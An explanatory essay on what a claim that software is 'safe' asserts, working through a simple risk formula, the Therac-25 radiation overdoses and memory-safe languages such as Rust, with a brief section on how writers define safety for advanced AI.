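# What "safe" means in software: does removing one failure mode make a system safe?

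## What a claim that software is safe asserts

Software safety is the branch of engineering concerned with programs whose failures can injure people, damage property or harm the environment. It took most of its vocabulary from earlier work on the safety of machines, aircraft and chemical plants. Programmers also use "safe" in a narrower sense, for code that cannot go wrong in some particular way. In the programming language Rust, for example, safe code is code that cannot cause certain memory errors. The two senses are easy to confuse, because an engineer who has removed a known way of failing will often call the result safe, and a buyer or a patient will take the word in its broader sense.

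Suppose a program sets the rate of a hospital drip by dividing the dose a doctor has ordered by the strength of the solution in the bag. If a nurse enters a dose of 8 milligrams an hour and a strength of 4 milligrams per millilitre, the program sets the pump to 2 millilitres an hour. If the nurse leaves the strength blank, the program stores it as 0. Division by 0 has no answer, and in many programming languages attempting it stops the program. The pump then halts and an alarm sounds, so somebody comes. A programmer who finds this crash in the logs replaces the division with a function called `safe_div`, which returns 0 when the divisor is 0 and otherwise divides normally. The program no longer crashes. Instead, it sets the pump to 0 millilitres an hour and displays that rate like any other, and the patient gets no drug. This may do little harm if the drug is a mild painkiller, but it may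 kill a patient who needs the drug to keep their blood pressure up.

The same function can also cause an overdose. Suppose another routine in the pump divides the milligrams given so far by the hours elapsed, and raises the flow whenever this average falls below the ordered dose. If a broken clock leaves the elapsed time at 0, `safe_div` returns 0 and the routine raises the flow, however much of the drug the patient has already received. On a shopping site, where the function might compute the average rating of an unrated product, returning 0 would at worst annoy the seller.

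*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual terms for analysing such a case. A fault is a defect in the design or code that can cause a failure, and it may lie dormant until some input activates it. A failure mode is one way the system can go wrong. In the drip program, the fault is that the program accepts a blank strength as 0. That fault could cause a halt or a silent wrong rate, and `safe_div` replaced the halt with the wrong rate without removing the fault. `safe_div` still met its author's specification, the precise statement of what a program must do, but the paper recognises that a service can also fail because the specification described the job badly.

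A hazard is a state of the system that, together with conditions around it, can lead to harm. Here the hazard is a pump delivering no drug to a patient who depends on it, and whether harm follows depends on how soon someone checks. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have dealt with the failure modes they know about, including risk from causes nobody has listed.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, says that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and that the public often misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word where they can and name the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe" floor covering becomes a "slip-resistant" one. By that advice, `safe_div` should have had a name like `div_or_zero`,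 which might have led a programmer writing code for a drip to ask whether zero was a good answer.

Yet the same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is much broader than protection from recognised hazards. The two formulations agree only where unrecognised hazards add little risk. They correspond to two claims an engineer can make. A relative safety claim is that a system will not fail in the ways named on a list, under stated assumptions. An overall safety claim is that the total risk of harm in actual use, from all causes, is acceptably low. "This function never stops the program because of a zero divisor" is a relative claim that anyone can check in a minute. Inspecting that function is not enough to establish an overall claim such as "This pump is safe to attach to patients".

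### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system can be unsafe even when every part does its job. Reliability therefore doesn't justify moving from the relative claim to the overall one, though many engineers would use it that way. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents, by which she means unplanned and unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

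Her simplest illustration is a pressure tank. Strengthening the tank, for example with thicker walls, makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure will be higher and the damage may be worse. In an invented example, a thin-walled tank that bursts once in 100 years and does 1 unit of damage each time averages 0.01 units of damage a year. A thick-walled tank that bursts once in 500 years and does 10 units of damage averages 0.02, so it carries twice the risk even though it is five times as reliable.

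*Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with machine-learned parts, adds a relief valve to Leveson's tank. The valve lets gas out when the pressure climbs too high, whatever the cause, so even a thin, less reliable tank never reaches the pressure at which a rupture would do great harm. Similarly, an interlock is an independent mechanism that blocks a machine's dangerous actions, whatever their cause. For the drip, an interlock could be a separate circuit that blocks any rate outside the drug's normal range and sounds an alarm.

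Software can cause an accident even when every part works correctly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals. The software took these to indicate touchdown, as its engineers had understood such signals to do, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both performed correctly, and the spacecraft crashed because the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. On this view, safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so an inspector can't determine whether a plant is safe by examining a single valve, even if that is enough to determine whether the valve is reliable.

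### What a fix does to the total risk

Suppose engineers have listed n failure modes for a system. Write $p_i$ for the probability that mode i occurs over some period of use, and $s_i$ for the severity of the harm if it does. The total risk is then

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i s_i + U$$

where U is the risk from causes that are not on the list. Now let a fix remove mode 1 completely, and let N be whatever new risk the fix brings with it. What remains is

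$$R' = R - p_1 s_1 + N = \sum_{i=2}^{n} p_i s_i + N + U$$

The system is safe overall only if R′ is below T, the level of risk people accept for this use. Evidence that mode 1 is gone shows that $p_1 s_1$ is gone, but it doesn't show how large the other listed terms are, how large N and U are, or where T should be.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a blank strength occurs once in 1,000 infusions and each resulting crash does 1 unit of harm, mostly through delay. Replacing the division function then removes 0.001 units of risk per infusion. If the silent zero goes unnoticed in half of those cases and does 100 units of harm each time, N is 0.05, fifty times the risk the fix removed.

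Safety measures can create new risks even without careless programming. Dulac and colleagues recount that in 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan nearly melted down when a piece of zirconium broke off inside it and stopped the flow of coolant to the core. The builders had installed that piece as an additional safety feature. ISO/IEC ask drafters of standards to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one.

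The formula is a simpler version of one in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. They object to multiplying probability by damage because the product can rate a rare catastrophe the same as a frequent nuisance. They would instead keep the whole curve, which shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage, for every amount. The curves of two designs may cross, in which case neither design is simply riskier than the other. That is a good reason not to treat R as a verdict on a system, but the sum is enough to show which quantities a fix changes and which it doesn't.

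U comes from an argument about nuclear power. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis, objected that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover the infinite ways a reactor can go wrong, and that the scenarios to worry about were the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and respond by adding a category called "other" to the list, with its own probability. They estimate that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, because anything that had happened would already be on the list.

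A statistician's rule of thumb is that after n trials without an event, one can be about 95 percent confident that the event's rate is below 3/n. So 3,000 infusions without a surprise put the rate of surprises below roughly 1 in 1,000. This doesn't limit how severe a surprise could be. It also holds only for the system and conditions tested, and every fix changes the system, so part of the record no longer applies.

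Kaplan and Garrick also point out that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios, so U alone cannot determine which option to choose. It does affect whether someone may call a system safe. *Safety* states that no technique for analysing hazards can guarantee a complete list, so engineers cannot be sure of eliminating U. They can still reduce it without completing the list. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anybody having predicted every cause of sinking. Similarly, a relief valve or an interlock reduces the risk from some unforeseen causes, provided they lead to the one dangerous state it guards against.

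Engineers cannot determine T by examining the machine. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to the current values of society and call for it to be reviewed when new technology makes improvement affordable. Kaplan and Garrick go further and hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, people accept a risk for a benefit, and stop accepting it once they can get the same benefit with less risk.

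### Disagreement over the word

Some writers on advanced AI set a much looser threshold for safety than makers of medical drips do. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in counting an artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) as "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This definition concerns the overall risk, without naming particular failure modes or requiring proof.

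The figure is better read as a measure of technical difficulty than as an acceptable level of risk. Soares believes that current methods are leading humanity to disaster. He also believes that anyone who got the chance of disaster below half, for an AI powerful enough to be useful, would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the chance much further. He compares this to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time, which engineers can usually improve a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because one standard way to improve such a circuit is to run it many times and take the majority answer, which nobody can do with AI deployments when the first may be fatal.

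In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim worries that people call AI systems safe without setting any threshold. He compares them with a metal rod, which a manufacturer can rate for a given load, duration and temperature range. A tester can then check whether the rod passes for a particular use. Language models have no comparable standard, because no agreed document states what a model must not do or where people should not use it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, covers known failure modes at best. Manheim argues that talk of verifying a model's safety is meaningless without such a standard, and that a model released without one is unsafe.

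One reader of the post objected that if the same rod went into the same car but the standard did not exist, the car would be just as safe, though using the rod would be foolish. The same reader added that a rod that passes is safe only if the standard is itself reasonable, and that "reasonable" has no definition, so people eventually have to rely on common sense or formalise everything. Another observed that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe without any standard for bears. Manheim partly conceded and offered a narrower claim, that nobody can call a system safe in some specific way without being able to say what unsafe in that way would be.

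That version seems right, and it survives both objections because it concerns what people are entitled to claim rather than how safe the thing actually is. But it supports only relative claims. A rod that passes its test will not fail in the ways the test covers. Whether the car is therefore safe depends entirely on whether the standard is reasonable, meaning that it omits nothing that matters.

Specialists still have not agreed on a definition of safety. In February 2025 a US National Science Foundation workshop brought together researchers in control theory, verification and machine learning, and one of its working groups discussed the question. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) states that no single concise definition exists. The participants' definitions fell into three groups. Some concerned the state of the system, and ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above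 the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". Others counted a system as safe if it withstands a given type of attack. The rest concerned people, who may find a system unsafe even when it meets every other definition, for instance because it cannot explain what it will do.

The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs care. Alur and colleagues note that safety could mean type safety in programming languages (the language stops a program from, say, treating a piece of text as a number), the absence of made-up statements in generative AI, and the avoidance of collisions in autonomous aircraft. Each of these is a relative claim that names a failure mode. "Bad things do not happen" is close to an overall claim and is the hardest to test.

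According to the formula, a relative claim supports an overall one when the other listed risks, the risk introduced by the fix and the unlisted risk are small in total, and someone has grounds for saying so. Those grounds should be easiest to find where engineers can specify a program's correct output. They can be missing even there, as with the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose maker fixed one fault while others remained. They should be hardest to find where the output is open-ended, as with a chat model that can write any text or an AI agent that can take any action on a computer. Nobody can list the acceptable and harmful forms of such output in advance, so U may be the largest term in the sum.

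## The Therac-25 radiation machine: fixing one fault at a time

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state company, installed eleven of them in American and Canadian clinics. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed three of them. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the events together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Twice, after changing the machine or planning to, AECL claimed to have made it safer by several orders of magnitude, and another overdose followed each time.

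The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays. The filter absorbed so much that this mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. Electron mode used no target or filter, and magnets spread the weaker beam to a safe concentration. A turntable held all this equipment and rotated the right pieces into the beam's path. In a third position, called field-light, it held a mirror so that the operator could line up the patient with ordinary light while the beam was off. The main hazard was that the machine could fire a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

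Machines of this kind traditionally had electromechanical interlocks against that hazard. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, kept them, and its computer only added convenience to hardware that could work alone. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out many of the interlocks. Leveson and Turner found that AECL's March 1983 safety analysis apparently covered only hardware failures. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained from the analysis. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason. In the risk formula, they left software faults in U, the unlisted risk, and reported the total without U.

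### The first three overdoses

On June 3, 1985, a 61-year-old woman was receiving electron treatment at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, after surgery for breast cancer. She felt intense heat and told the technician she had been burned, but the technician said this was impossible. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. Still asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. AECL did not investigate or change anything.

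The second overdose came seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario. After five seconds, the machine paused and displayed the error "H-tilt" and the words "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", as Therac-25 operators did many times a week. The machine kept pausing in the same way, and after the fifth pause it shut down fully. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed it replaced had she lived.

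AECL could not reproduce what had happened. Its engineers suspected the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. They found that one failed switch could make the position ambiguous. They also found that the turntable's locking plunger could extend when the turntable was far out of place, giving a second false signal. They changed the design so that the computer could still read the position with any one switch broken, and added a software check that the switches responded as the turntable moved.

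These were real weaknesses, but nobody had shown that they caused the overdose. Tests of the switch were inconclusive, and AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". It still told hospitals that the new design was an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000-fold.

Others who examined the machine wanted a broader remedy. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau also asked AECL for an independent interlock, and it wanted certain dose errors to end the treatment so that the operator could not simply press P to resume. AECL did not install the interlock at that time, and it responded to the other request by cutting the number of retries from five to three.

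The third overdose happened in December 1985 in Yakima, Washington, on a machine that AECL had modified in September. A woman developed a striped red burn on her hip. The staff ruled out her chemotherapy as the cause, then X-rayed the heating pad she slept on and found that its wires did not match the stripes. In February 1986 AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

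The woman survived after surgery and skin grafts. A year later, after another overdose at the same hospital, its physicist explained why the staff had not suspected the machine in her case. He wrote that, given the improvement of five orders of magnitude AECL had described in its letter, they "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

### What a 100,000-fold improvement requires

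Let mode 1 be an overdose caused by a failed microswitch, and suppose that AECL's change removed it completely. The risk formula gives the ratio of the new total risk to the old one, and the claim requires that ratio to be no more than 1 in 100,000:

$$\frac{R'}{R} = 1 - \frac{p_1 s_1}{R} + \frac{N}{R} \le 10^{-5}$$

N, the new risk from the fix, cannot be below zero. It follows that

$$\frac{p_1 s_1}{R} \ge 1 - 10^{-5} = 0.99999$$

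The switch must therefore have caused at least 99.999 percent of the machine's total risk, and every other cause combined, including all of the software, at most 0.001 percent.

Nobody could know this while the switch was only the suspected cause. Suppose the engineers had thought there was a 90 percent chance that the switch caused all the risk and a 10 percent chance that it caused none. Even a perfect repair would then have left an expected 10 percent of the risk, a tenfold improvement. To expect a 100,000-fold improvement, they would have had to be 99.999 percent sure that the switch caused all the risk.

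Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about 1 in 100,000, combined with the other interlocks. If one failed switch could give the computer false information before the change, and two had to fail together afterwards, the probability would drop from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$, or five orders of magnitude, provided the switches fail independently. The figure may therefore have been correct as a relative claim about failed switches. The Yakima staff took it as a claim about the machine's overall safety, which was somewhat understandable because AECL used it that way too. According to *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, AECL used the figure as part of its evidence that its machine could not have caused the Yakima burn.

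### The Tyler fault

On March 21, 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, was setting up a treatment on a Therac-25 when she typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. The clinic had already treated more than 500 patients with the machine. She corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose far smaller than she had ordered, so she pressed P to continue. She couldn't hear or see the patient because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the accident.

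AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found nothing that could have caused one. The clinic resumed treatment on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. The machine burned the side of the patient's face, and he died within three weeks.

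The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. The error depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer who tried to repeat it failed until Hager told him to type quickly.

The reason lay in the way the program divided its work. Several tasks ran side by side and exchanged information through shared variables, which are places in memory that more than one task can read or change. This makes possible a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which tasks happen to act. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence from AECL's own description:

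1. The operator typed "x" and moved the cursor down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The task that handled the keyboard marked data entry as complete.
2. A second task read the mode, looked up the machine settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. Within those 8 seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen now showed electron mode.
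4. The second task should have noticed the edit. It paused for each magnet in turn and could look for edits during each pause, but it did so only while a certain flag was on. The program switched that flag off at the end of the first pause, so the task missed any later edit.
5. A third task, which controlled the turntable, did read the new mode, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. Once the magnets were set, the second task saw that data entry was complete and let the treatment proceed. The settings were for X-rays and the turntable was in position for electrons. The software apparently never compared the two.

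A beam at the strength used for X-rays then reached the patient without passing through the target or the filter. It overwhelmed the ion chambers, which measured the dose, so the screen showed a small dose when the patient had received an enormous one.

AECL's repair kept the flag on until the task had set all the magnets. The same routine had another fault. The variable that marked data entry as complete recorded that the cursor had reached the command line, but not whether it was still there, so AECL added a variable to record that.

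As a stopgap until these repairs were ready, AECL told clinics in a letter on April 15 to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape, so that an operator who mistyped would have to re-enter the whole prescription. The FDA complained that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In early May, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

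AECL had seen a similar problem before. Its quality control manager testified in one of the lawsuits that clinics had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode twice in 1985, and that AECL believed each time that it had fixed the fault. It is impossible to establish whether those problems had anything to do with the deaths in Tyler.

### A second fault, at Yakima

In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that its corrective plan improved safety by "many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated lethal doses of the kind delivered in Tyler. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging revisions, and AECL had installed none of the permanent changes, when the Yakima machine overdosed another patient on January 17, 1987. He should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

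This time the fault was in how the software decided whether to check the turntable's position, not in how it handled editing. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, and then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. While the machine waited for such steps, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Any value other than 0 made another task check the turntable's position. A value of 0 meant everything was consistent and no check was needed.

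Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator happened to give the command on one of those passes. The beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding 1.

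Ordinary testing would easily have missed this. If each command fell on a random pass, a tester who gave the command 100 times would still have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the fault. AECL's tests after the accident showed the machine in perfect working order, and its engineers spent a week on the hardware before they found the flaw in the software.

Even a perfect fix to the data-entry code would have left this counter unchanged. Ed Miller of the FDA thought that the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and that the microswitch changes "did not really solve the problem". Leveson and Turner consider this plausible but say that nobody can determine which fault caused the Hamilton accident or the 1985 accidents in Marietta and Yakima. If Miller was right, the changes AECL made in September 1985 removed far less than 99.999 percent of the risk, and may have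 removed almost none.

### The same fault behind interlocks

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. His centre used one to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, then ran for months without trouble. Borger found that the students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. Leveson and Turner report that the cause was the same bug as in the Therac-25.

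On the Therac-20, though, protective circuits independent of the computer monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on. The fault may well have occurred more often in Chicago than on any Therac-25, which would make its probability, p, higher, but its severity, s, was only the cost of a fuse.

The interlocks also hid the fault. AECL's engineers had borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for the Therac-25's electron mode. Years of use without injury showed only that those routines were harmless when combined with the Therac-20's protective circuits. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

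### The interlocks AECL added

By February 1987 the FDA no longer expected software repairs to be enough. In an internal memorandum, the director of its radiological products division wrote that the agency could not possibly find all the ways in which the software might fail. He thought the plan would probably correct the Tyler faults but could not say the same for the safety of the entire system. The agency already knew of two other problems. Some editing keys could start the beam, and the program could silently replace a very low dose with a stored value. On February 10 the FDA told AECL that the machine needed a hardware interlock on the turntable, and asked the company to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment. That recommendation stood until August.

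The final plan, of July 1987, repaired the known faults and made more than twenty other changes to the software. It also added several protections in hardware, which Leveson and Turner list:

- A circuit would shut off the beam after a single pulse above a safe level. The earlier software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.
- The beam could not come on if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions.
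- In X-ray mode, an interlock would ensure that the target and the filter were in place.
- A potentiometer would show operators exactly where the turntable was, as the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier.

Like a relief valve, these devices respond to the dangerous state, whatever caused it. A quick edit, a counter that returns to zero, a broken switch and an undiscovered bug are very different faults, but each can burn a patient only if the beam is strong and the wrong equipment is in front of it. An engineer can list a turntable's few positions far more easily than the ways a program might put it in the wrong one.

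Interlocks have limits too. A circuit that trips on high pulses does not prevent underdoses, and clinics had also complained of problems that gave patients 10 to 30 percent too little radiation. An interlock also needs a working sensor and a correct design. When the FDA reviewed the new turntable circuit, it questioned the reliability of the potentiometer and found that AECL's description had swapped the "high" and "low" signals.

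An outside consultant inspected the code that spread the electron beam and selected its energy, and found no faults. But the code was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection gave little confidence in either part. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions that worked independently of the computer.

### Repairs and the safety of the whole

Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it was found did not make the device safe. They argue that there will always be another bug, and that safety is a quality of the whole system in which the software runs, including people and institutions. AECL had no procedure for following up accident reports, and it told both Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no other accidents. At one clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate errors on some days, so operators had learned to ignore them. The software was also reliable in the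 ordinary sense. According to *Medical Devices*, it worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and AECL took that as proof of safety. By a statistical rule of thumb, even 30,000 treatments without an accident would be compatible with one overdose in 10,000.

The repairs were still worth making because they removed real faults, at least two of which had killed people. The FDA required them alongside the interlocks. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 death if clinics had had them in time. That is possible, but the hardware shutdown in that plan relied on readings from the ion chambers, and in the field-light position no ion chamber was in the beam's path. During the accident, the console showed no dose. The FDA insisted on the turntable interlock after this overdose.

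The FDA accepted the plan once it included that interlock. Miller wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone and would not be surprised by more, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. This is close to an overall safety claim. He could make it without a complete list of faults because it rested on the interlocks as well as the repairs.

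"There is always another software bug" is a broad conclusion to draw from one badly made program. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software in assembly language, with very little documentation and apparently minimal testing of its separate parts. Better methods would surely have left fewer faults, and Leveson and Turner call good software engineering a minimum requirement. But they also note that the Therac-25 was unusual in failing through coding errors. Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements. Removing every coding error would not have prevented those accidents, because the programs did what their specifications asked and the specifications were wrong.

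## Memory-safe programming languages: removing a whole class of faults

AECL repaired the Therac-25's software one fault at a time, usually after an overdose had exposed the fault. Designers of programming languages can instead rule out a whole class of faults in advance, so that nobody has to find each one. The best-known example is memory safety, which prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not access.

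### Buffer overflows

A program keeps its data in memory, which is a long row of numbered bytes. A buffer is a stretch of that row with a fixed purpose and length. Suppose a login program has an 8-byte buffer for the user's name, and the next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The program copies into the buffer whatever the user types. "Margaret" fits exactly. If an attacker sends eight letters followed by a byte with the value 1, the ninth byte overwrites the administrator flag, an error called a buffer overflow, and the attacker becomes an administrator.

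C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, do not require programs to check that input fits in its buffer. An overflow causes "undefined behaviour", meaning the language sets no limit on what the program may do next. Reading past the end of a buffer can be just as harmful as writing past it. The Heartbleed attack on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, read past the end of a buffer to obtain sensitive data from unrelated parts of the program.

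A memory-safe language keeps a record of each buffer's length and checks every access against it. The Rust Book has a short program that tries to read the item at position 99 in a list of 3. In C, the program might return whatever was at that place in memory. In Rust, it stops with an error message. Another common memory error is to return a piece of memory to the system and then keep using its address, where the system may have put something else. Rust's compiler rejects code that could do this before the program runs. Java avoids the problem by freeing memory only once nothing in the program can reach it.

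### What the guarantee covers

*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) gives two reasons not to define memory safety as a list of excluded errors. First, programmers disagree about which errors belong on the list, since many working C programs deliberately manipulate addresses in ways that the language standard leaves undefined. Second, the error matters less than its consequences. Java and C programs can both try to read past the end of an array, but the outcome is predictable in Java, whereas in C it depends on how the compiler arranged the memory.

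They instead define memory safety by what a programmer may conclude about a piece of code without studying it in detail. They use a small model language in which a pointer, the value that gives the location of some data, consists of an identifier for a block of memory and a position within that block. A program can obtain an identifier by allocating a block or by finding a pointer in memory it can already reach, but it cannot make one up. Any access outside an existing block stops the program with an error.

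Let c be a piece of code, let $s_1$ be the part of memory it can reach, and let $s_2$ be the rest. Now replace the rest with different contents, $t_2$, which c cannot reach either. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues prove that the two runs must end in the same way. Either both go on forever, or both stop with an error, or both finish with

$$\mathrm{run}(c,\ s_1 \cup s_2) = s_1' \cup s_2 \qquad \mathrm{run}(c,\ s_1 \cup t_2) = s_1' \cup t_2$$

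where $s_1'$ is the same both times, apart from the identifiers of newly allocated blocks. The unreachable part comes out exactly as it went in, so c cannot affect it. The result $s_1'$ does not depend on the unreachable part, so c cannot be affected by it or learn anything from it. The name for this property is noninterference.

The paper's running example is a routine that decodes JPEG images. If a browser uses a decoder written in a memory-safe language, and the decoder has no pointer to the browser's passwords or its list of trusted websites, then no image, however malicious, can make the decoder steal the passwords or change the list. Nobody has to read the decoder's code to know this. AECL had no such guarantee for the Therac-25, where each repair covered one path through one program.

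But the theorem puts no conditions on $s_1'$, so the decoder may still turn a photograph of a cat into a grey square. The theorem also explicitly allows the decoder to run forever or stop with an error. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that no real system strictly satisfies their properties. Real memory is finite, for instance, so a failed request for more memory reveals something about how much the other parts of the program are using. Some languages also let a program convert a pointer into an ordinary number, which can leak information about unreachable memory, although Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues prove that the code still cannot change that memory.

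### What Rust counts as safe

Rust gives programmers control over memory similar to C's while checking most of what they do with it. An operating system has to work with hardware and older C code in ways Rust cannot check, so Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as `unsafe` and calls all other code "safe". Inside an `unsafe` block, programmers may do a few extra things, such as following an unchecked pointer, and the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for getting them right.

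Rust's manual on unsafe code gives "safe" a narrow meaning. The language prevents undefined behaviour, and the manual lists the causes, such as following a pointer to memory that no longer exists. It then lists operations that Rust considers safe. A safe program may deadlock, with its parts waiting for each other forever. It may also leak memory, let a number overflow, stop abruptly, or "Delete the production database". Deleting a database takes one valid command and breaks no rule about memory. The manual adds that a program that does any of this is probably incorrect, but that preventing it in every case would be impractical.

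Rust's definition of safe code allows both kinds of Therac-25 fault that Leveson and Turner traced in detail. At Yakima, a one-byte counter went from 255 back to 0 and the software skipped a check. According to *Behavior not considered unsafe*, a page of Rust's reference manual, a program built for debugging must panic when a number overflows like this, but other builds may silently wrap round to 0. The same software written in Rust could therefore have skipped the check on every 256th pass. The fault at Tyler was a race condition. Rust prevents one kind of race, in which two tasks use the same memory at once without coordination and at least one changes it. But the Tyler software missed the operator's correction because it checked for edits at the wrong times, and a Rust program could make the same mistake even if its tasks took turns using the memory.

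### Google's figures for Android

Removing this class of faults still helps a great deal. The best evidence comes from Android, the most widely used phone operating system, where Google writes a growing share of new code in Rust instead of C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The industry's usual figure is 70 percent. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw multiplied.

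Vander Stoep also compares the rates of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust and its C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++. He calls the difference "more than 1000x", although the two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000.

The claim holds even though the Rust rate is based on a single flaw. If flaws turn up at random, finding one gives 95 percent confidence that the expected number was below about 4.7. That puts the rate below 0.95 per million lines, still about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. A more serious difficulty is that the two rates may not be fully comparable, because researchers and attackers have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, and nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered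 in either language. This probably makes Rust look somewhat safer than it is, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a thousandfold difference.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a program that reads image files, and it was in code marked `unsafe`. Google fixed it before any public release. Even if it had shipped, Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made the flaw useless to attackers on devices that use Scudo. Scudo surrounds certain blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch, so an overflow crashes the program instead of silently overwriting other memory. Like the Therac-25's later interlocks, a guard page works whatever mistake led to the overflow. The guard page also helped Google's engineers notice the flaw, but their crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed them down.

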